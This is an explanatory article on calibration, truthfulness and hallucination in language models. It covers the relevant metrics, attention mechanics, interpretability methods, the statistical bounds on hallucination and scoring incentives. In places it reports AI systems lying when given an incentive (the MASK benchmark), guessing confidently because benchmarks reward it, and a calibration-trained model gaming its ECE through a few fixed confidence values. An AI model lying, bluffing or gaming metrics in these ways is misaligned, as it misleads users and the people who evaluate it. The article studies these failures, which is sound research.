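# Calibration and truthfulness in language models, and the role of attention in hallucination

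## What calibration, truthfulness, hallucination and attention mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write their answers one token at a time. The answers are usually fluent and often right, but the wrong ones tend to read just like the right ones. Researchers have a few terms for describing this.

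In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example to which most of these terms apply. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Each of these dates is a *hallucination*, fluent output that is false or that the material supplied to the model does not support. The prompt invited *abstention*, a reply such as "I don't know", but the model did not abstain. Its *stated confidence*, the confidence an answer expresses in words or numbers, was high by implication, since giving a bare date after "only if you know" amounts to claiming knowledge. But the model gave three different dates, and it would have repeated one date if it had assigned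 nearly all its probability to it. Its probabilities were therefore probably more spread out, and the network may well have computed something like uncertainty that its answers did not express.

Hallucinations come in two kinds. A *factual hallucination* is false about the world, while a *contextual hallucination* has no support in the text or image the user supplied. If a model summarises an annual report that never names the company's chief executive, and the summary gives the correct name, the name is a contextual hallucination even though it is true. If the report wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia and the summary repeats the error, the summary is faithful to its source but false about the world. Kalai and colleagues draw a similar line between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or reality. Their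 intrinsic example is DeepSeek-V3's count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which was 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. The contextual kind is a little wider than their intrinsic kind because it includes additions that the supplied text neither supports nor contradicts.

Some definitions of hallucination include confidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. A definition that leaves confidence out is more useful, because it also counts false answers offered with hesitation and lets us ask how confidence and falsehood are related.

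### Accuracy, calibration, truthfulness and honesty

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. For truthfulness and honesty, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, offer definitions in logical notation, where S is any statement:

- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
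- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful, but a system can be truthful without meeting either condition. In practice truthfulness is a matter of degree, because any system that makes many statements will get some wrong.

A model can do well on one of these four properties and badly on another. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, with 50% confidence in every answer, is accurate but badly calibrated, and it still asserts ten falsehoods. A model that answers 30 correctly, with 30% confidence in every answer, is perfectly calibrated but mostly wrong. A model that replies "I don't know" to all 100 never states a falsehood but has an accuracy of zero.

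A model's honesty depends on whether its answers match its internal states, so an honest answer can be false. Suppose a model internally represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. Answering "Sydney" would be honest but wrong, while answering "Canberra" because training happened to reward that string would be truthful but dishonest. Honesty about confidence can also differ from calibration. A model might honestly report its internal estimate of 90% but be right only half the time. Another might be calibrated but dishonest, reporting 70% confidence in every answer and being right 70% of the time, while its internal estimates range from 40% to nearly 100%.

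Judging whether a model is honest requires knowing what it believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty is operationally undefined where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses as true. This difficulty is partly why Evans and colleagues wanted standards for AI systems to rest on truthfulness, which an evaluator can check against the world. They also worried about "strategic delusion", in which training that rewards both honesty and some false statement gives a system an incentive to believe the falsehood.

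Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid the problem by defining belief through behaviour. They first give a model a prompt that gives it an incentive to assert something false. Then they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, treat a consistent answer as its belief, and count the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training correlated strongly with the accuracy of beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). So greater accuracy can come without greater honesty in real models as well as in thought experiments, at least for models of early 2025 under pressure. The method is limited because it doesn't examine the network's hidden states. A model that gives the same false answer in both conditions counts as honest whatever those states contain.

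People use these terms differently, which causes confusion. Under guidelines published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a "truthful" model sincerely asserts only what it believes, which is honesty in the sense above. Being "calibrated" partly means conveying exactly as much confidence as the model has. This too compares what the model says with its internal state, so a model could meet this standard while being wrong most of the time.

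### TruthfulQA: good prediction, false answers

A network that learns to predict human writing also learns what people get wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, in categories such as health and law, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions test for *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that have a high probability in the training text. For example, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. People often write this, so a better fit to the training data would not correct the error. A better fit would help with other errors, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), which it gave because it had failed to learn multiplication.

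The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. The scoring counted "No comment" as truthful, so the researchers also recorded whether answers were informative. GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative on 21% of questions, and the human's on 87%.

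The size trend seems to come more from misconceptions than from the wording of the questions. Wording was a possible cause because, while writing the test, Lin and colleagues threw out questions that GPT-3 reliably got right, which might have left a set with odd phrasings that large models handle badly. To check, they changed one to three words in questions to turn them into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. They also paraphrased the original questions, and the scores hardly changed. They admit that subtler semantic weaknesses are harder to rule out.

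The mirror question also shows that one has to ask what a model is calibrated *about*. If 60% of the relevant training text continues with bad luck, then a model that predicts text perfectly gives that continuation a probability of 60%. It is well calibrated about what people write. About mirrors it is just wrong. (Whether training and scoring also push models to guess is a further argument, separate from imitation.)

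Larger models no longer tend to score lower on TruthfulQA. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, reported that the most capable models now tend to score highest. Scores rise with size even for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, appears to raise scores substantially further.

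The test's correct answers can also often be identified without seeing the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The test's makers replaced that version with a choice between one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then described a classifier that separated true from false answers in the new version with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, again without the question. The classifier used six surface features, such as length and hedging, and the number of negations contributed most to its accuracy. This is only partly a defect, since the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. But a truth detector trained on these answers may learn to detect negation instead of truth.

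### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the model's confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. Nobody can check this for every value of $p$ with a finite number of answers, so the usual practice is to sort answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

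$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

For example, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and three are right; three answers a confidence of 0.6, and two are right; and two answers a confidence of 0.3, and one is right. With one bin for each confidence level, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3, |0.667 − 0.6| = 0.067 and |0.5 − 0.3| = 0.2. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.21. The result depends on the choice of bins. If all ten answers go in a single bin, accuracy is 0.6, mean confidence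 is 0.69, and the ECE drops to 0.09, because overconfidence in the 0.9 answers and underconfidence in the others partly cancel.

The *Brier score* avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_j$ and the outcome $z_j$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

Lower is better. Neither number directly measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what a user is likely to want to know. *AUROC* measures this. It is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs and ties in 9, so the AUROC is (8 + 9/2)/24, or 0.52.

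Here are the same ten answers under that scheme and two others, with bins 0.1 wide:

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, as above | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for each right answer, 0.95 for each wrong one | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A constant confidence equal to the average accuracy has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answer to trust. The scheme in the bottom row has a very poor ECE, but it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so its confidence values only need rescaling.

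The constant-confidence trap occurs in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated stated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

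### Inside a transformer layer

Anyone with a set of answers and an answer key can measure calibration, but tracing a false answer to its source requires looking inside the network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design most current language models are based on. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its *hidden state* (512 numbers in the original), which includes information about the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these states. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a *feed-forward layer*, which processes one token at a time. Both add their output to the existing hidden state, so earlier information can persist. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

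The attention part consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. A rough analogy is a filing cabinet, with the query as the search term, the key as the label on a folder and the value as what the folder contains. With the vectors for all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

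$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{T}$ gives a matching score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate, since long vectors tend to give large products, which would make the softmax almost all-or-nothing and hard to train. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. These are the *attention weights*. The head's output is the average of the value vectors in those proportions. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and what came before.

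Consider three tokens, "The", "Australian" and "capital", and one head's output at "capital". Let $d_k = 4$ and use these invented vectors:

- the query of "capital" is (1, 1, 1, 1);
- the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "The", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "Australian" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "capital";
- the values are (0.1, 0.1) for "The", (4, 0) for "Australian" and (0, 1) for "capital".

Multiplying the query by each key and adding up gives scores of 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output is

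0.665 × (0.1, 0.1) + 0.245 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 1) ≈ (1.05, 0.16).

"The" received two thirds of the attention but supplied only about 6% of the first number. The rest came from "Australian", whose value vector is large. Something similar happens in real models with attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. So an attention weight alone is a poor guide to how much information a head moved.

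The original design had eight attention heads per layer. The layer joins their outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state of "capital". The feed-forward layer then computes $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$ from that state $x$ alone, where the $W$s and $b$s are learned numbers. Much of a model's learned knowledge appears to be stored in the feed-forward layers. A model could therefore name the wrong capital because a head retrieved the wrong information or because a feed-forward layer never stored the right answer.

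### Correlation and cause

Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" and a researcher suspects that a particular attention head caused the error. The easiest evidence to get is correlational. The head's attention weights might look different when answers are wrong, or a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states (its internal numbers), might predict which answers are false. If the probe is right 85% of the time, the hidden states contain something that correlates with falsehood in this data, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

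The probe may be detecting a feature other than the concept it was trained to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes representations that did not contain a concept. A probe for that concept was about 50% accurate, as expected, when the concept was unrelated to anything else in the data. The probe's accuracy rose as the concept became more correlated with a feature that the representations did contain. The negations in TruthfulQA could be such a feature.

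The probe may also be learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang found that probes can reach high accuracy on random control tasks, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites this result as a caution about probe scores. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains the remedy, which is to report *selectivity*, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

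Even a clean, selective probe doesn't show whether later layers use the information it finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and says that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. To test for causation, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

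*Ablation* switches off part of a model. The simplest way is to set an attention head's output to zero, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero there, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that such unnatural activations can undermine the analysis. The model might fail because of general damage rather than the loss of what that head does. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output, or its outputs on other inputs drawn at random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that the first method inserts an average activation, while the second averages the effects of many real ones. Finding no effect is also ambiguous, since another head may do the same job.

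*Patching* replaces a part's output with that of another run. In outline, following the procedure in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

1. Run the model on "The capital of Australia is" and store the head's output.
2. Run it on "The capital of France is", but insert the stored output in place of the head's own.
3. Measure how much probability moves from "Paris" to "Canberra".

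This direction, known as denoising, tests what restores a behaviour. The reverse, noising, inserts the French output into the Australian run and tests what breaks it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends both over ablation, partly because they keep the network closer to its normal range. The two can give different results, which helps show how components work together. If two heads each carry the country's name independently, patching in either one restores the answer, and breaking only one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one ruins the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this in terms of sufficiency and necessity.

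*Steering* adds a chosen direction $v$ to a hidden state $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe. If the probe found a "truth direction", adding it should change how often the model gives true answers, so steering is a natural follow-up to probing. Some authors use "activation patching" loosely to include operations like this, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes keeping the terms separate. The distinction is useful because a patch inserts values that the model computed on a real input, whereas steering can produce a hidden state that no input would. Successful steering shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the model relies on it without steering. A large enough $\alpha$ will disturb almost any output, so the result means little without a comparison against random directions of the same length.

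## Why training and scoring produce confident errors

Some false answers are predictable from the training data alone. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so if the date never appeared in its training text, it can only guess or abstain. According to the statistical account of hallucination, training a model to predict text makes it guess at such facts, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward the guessing. This account would apply equally to a model without attention.

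### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a base model produces falsehoods about *arbitrary facts*, which no rule can determine. Their example is a report that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. By contrast, 572 < 120523 is a systematic fact, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work, even if nobody ever wrote it down.

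The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world doesn't change, and there is no prompt to mislead the model. The question is how much of the text it generates is false.

The theorem applies to calibrated models, but in a special sense of the word. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that a piece of real text states $y$, and $g(y)$ for the probability that the model's own text does. The model is calibrated if, for every $z$, the statements it generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in real text:

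$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\,[\,p(y) \mid g(y) = z\,] = z$$

Suppose there are only four possible statements. A, B and C are true and make up 50%, 30% and 20% of real text, while D is false and never appears. A model that generates A and B 40% of the time each, and C and D 10% of the time each, is perfectly calibrated, because A and B average 40% in real text and C and D average 10%. But 10% of the statements it generates are false.

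Calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense is different from agreement between confidence and accuracy. Statement A is certainly true, yet the model gives it only 40%, because that probability is a forecast of how often people state A, not a degree of belief in it. A chatbot whose stated confidence always matched its accuracy might not be calibrated in their sense, for instance if it abstained far more often than people do in writing. They define calibration over statements because the same fact can be worded in many ways, so the probabilities of single tokens mean little. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated token by token but produced mostly gibberish.

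For a calibrated or nearly calibrated model, the simplest version of the theorem gives, with at least 99% probability over training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by $n$. The fraction compares the number of true statements with the number of false ones of the same type. It is tiny for statements about lunches, for example, because far more lunches could have happened than did. The theorem also assumes that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement look more likely to be true than another.

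The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to predict how often fresh text will contain facts the model hasn't seen. If a fifth of the lunch reports in the training data appear once, about a fifth of the reports in fresh text will be new to the model. To be calibrated, the model has to give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

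Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why many facts may appear only once even in a training set the size of the web. Developers work to remove duplicates, and in many naturally occurring distributions a constant share of items appears only once however large the sample grows. Minutes of public meetings, for example, contain many such facts.

This lower limit can't be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude program that memorises every fact in the training data, then outputs a random unseen statement with probability $\widehat{MF}$ and a memorised fact otherwise. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most $\widehat{MF}$.

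In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data grew. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, the model became less calibrated and in some cases hallucinated half as often. The effect was largest where many facts appeared once. The theorem allows miscalibration to reduce hallucination but does not require it to, so this result is additional evidence, although it comes from a setting in which the researchers controlled how often each fact appeared.

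### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in the 2025 paper that supplied the birthday example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*.

Their main idea is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Imagine a test made up half of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half of false statements drawn at random. The task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible false statements. With $\mathcal{V}$ for the set of valid ones, the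 result is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own text scores above the threshold and how often real text does.

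Ignoring abstention, there are 365 possible statements about the birthday of a person whose birthday the model has never seen, of which one is valid and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No date exceeds the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

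The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice the statement's weight in the test. If it rejects true statements, it gives low probability to some statements that occur in real text. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. There are too few true statements with such small probabilities to make up that share, so the rest are false.

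All this would matter little if $\delta$ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Training minimises a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to real text. If the model's own text scores above the threshold less often than real text does, then multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by a number slightly larger than 1, and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would reduce the loss. $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier, measured where the multiplier is 1, so $\delta$ is zero at a minimum of the loss. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold, and even a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly satisfies it.

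For arbitrary facts, the general bound leads back to the once-seen rate. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, each a prompt with a response, and let sr be the number of prompts that receive exactly one real answer in the data, divided by $N$. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $W$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

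Suppose that 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a training set of a billion examples about birthdays. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so $2/W$ is 0.5%. The last term, (124 + 35)/31,623, is also 0.5%. Subtracting both from 20% shows that a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 19% of birthday prompts. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error rate of the best calibrated method. Here it is 20.0%, about one percentage point above the lower bound. With only 10,000 examples, the last term alone would be 90%, so the lower bound would fall below zero and give no information.

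The 20% applies to prompts that come up as often as they do in the training data. The people the model saw only once aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised their birthdays. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, because a calibrated model abstains about as often as that response appears in its training text, which may be much less often than the model lacks the answer.

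The same inequality also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so when it completes "She lost it and was completely out of", it has no basis for picking "her mind" over "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time if "She" and "He" are equally common and these are the only completions. They suggest that miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a similar failure, because the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out before answering and gets the count right.

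### How far the bounds reach

The title of the 2024 paper overstates its theorem. A program never states a falsehood if it always replies "I don't know", or if it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise abstains. Kalai and colleagues raise both cases and reply that such programs avoid errors by being badly calibrated. For example, if 5% of real text consists of "I don't know", a program that says nothing else rejects the other 95% of valid text, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.95. But $\delta$ is 1 − 0.05, also 0.95, so the bound falls to zero or below. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for models that imitate the distribution of text well, as base models do. Post-training can change this, and often makes models less calibrated.

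Kalai and Vempala say that many facts fall outside the theorem. Country capitals appear so often in training data that their once-seen rate is near zero, so the bound allows a model to get them all right, as models mostly do. There is also no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong. Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. People list their publications on web pages, CVs and indexes, so few references should appear only once, yet invented ones were among the best-known hallucinations. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but they must have another cause. Both papers suggest limits of the model itself, such as too little capacity to store so many titles.

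The theorem also does not cover contextual hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must add unsupported claims to a summary, because the summary can be checked against the source. The statistical account therefore best explains why models invent facts they never had a chance to learn. It is much less useful for explaining errors about facts that appear often in the training data or about text in the prompt, and these errors leave the most for a mechanism such as attention to explain.

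The real rate could also differ from the bound because the setting is idealised. Errors in the training data would push the rate above the bound. But real facts overlap, and real documents contain several facts, which Kalai and Vempala concede might help a model and lower the minimum.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, yet confident errors persist. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even when guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

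"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, including tests of programming, mathematics and graduate-level science. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. On that scale, an abstention might earn 3 or 4 points, less than the 5 or 6 that a "fair" reply containing factual errors could earn.

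This affects how models rank. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
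| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini in the first comparison, although o4-mini makes nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly. When told to guess, it answered almost every question, which raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was correct, so its earlier abstentions were justified.

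The traditional remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −$L$. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of $L$ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t = L/(1+L)$, so a threshold of $t$ needs a penalty of $L = t/(1-t)$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, one that is 70% likely loses 0.2, and one that is exactly 75% likely scores the same whether it answers or abstains. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Awarding $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

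Penalties of this kind are old, and some school examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, a format they call an *open rubric*, and they want established benchmarks to adopt it. Without a stated penalty, a model has to guess how cautious to be. Stating it lets the model guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, and lets an evaluator check whether it does.

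The researchers tested a simple remedy for hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the scoring was unstated, the remedy reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When an open rubric stated the scoring, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. The result at zero penalty is a little less impressive than it sounds, because there the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

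Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a developer from adopting a fix. It doesn't show that such scores caused the models' confident guessing. Testing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. The causal claim rests on the argument about incentives, which is plausible given how closely developers watch these benchmarks, but other parts of post-training could also favour confident answers. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under an open rubric might not carry over to ordinary conversation.

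With better knowledge or web search, models would need to guess less often, but they would still have the same incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues write in a summary for OpenAI that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. When a search finds nothing, a test that marks answers only as right or wrong still rewards a guess.

### AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises errors

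One public benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), does penalize wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and consists of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the overall score ranges from −100 to 100. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 means that answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, rather than among all responses.

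In the first results, from November 2025, only three models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, all with scores slightly above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. That was less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most accurate models but lost that advantage by guessing.

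Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though the questions have become harder. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, so the new scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67).

These two numbers let us estimate how often the leader, the best-informed model on the list, answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. It gets 79 of every 100 questions right. The net score of 67 is correct answers minus wrong ones, so it gets 12 wrong, and the remaining 9 are abstentions or partial answers. So it gives a wrong answer on 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't get fully right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from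 about 51% to 63%.

The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, reached by Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. That rate means at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12 for Claude Fable 5.2. The tradeoff is lower coverage. Both models rank below the third-placed score of 64, which implies that neither answers more than about 66% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate at 8%, so a low hallucination rate doesn't require broad knowledge.

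Differences this large between current models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them. This is what we would expect from the argument about scoring, but the models differ in too many other ways to single out scoring as the cause. Which model looks best also depends on the penalty for errors. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so that it gets 1.6% wrong (4% of the remaining 40%). Its net score is 58, well behind Claude Fable 5.2's 67. If the penalty were 3 and both models gave the same answers, the first model would score 55 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 43.

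## Whether output probabilities match accuracy

A model can hold back its bad guesses only if something in it separates likely hits from likely misses. The obvious candidate is the probabilities it already computes. Researchers turn these into a confidence in three main ways:

- They ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability the model gives to the letter of its chosen option.
- They show the model an answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of "A".
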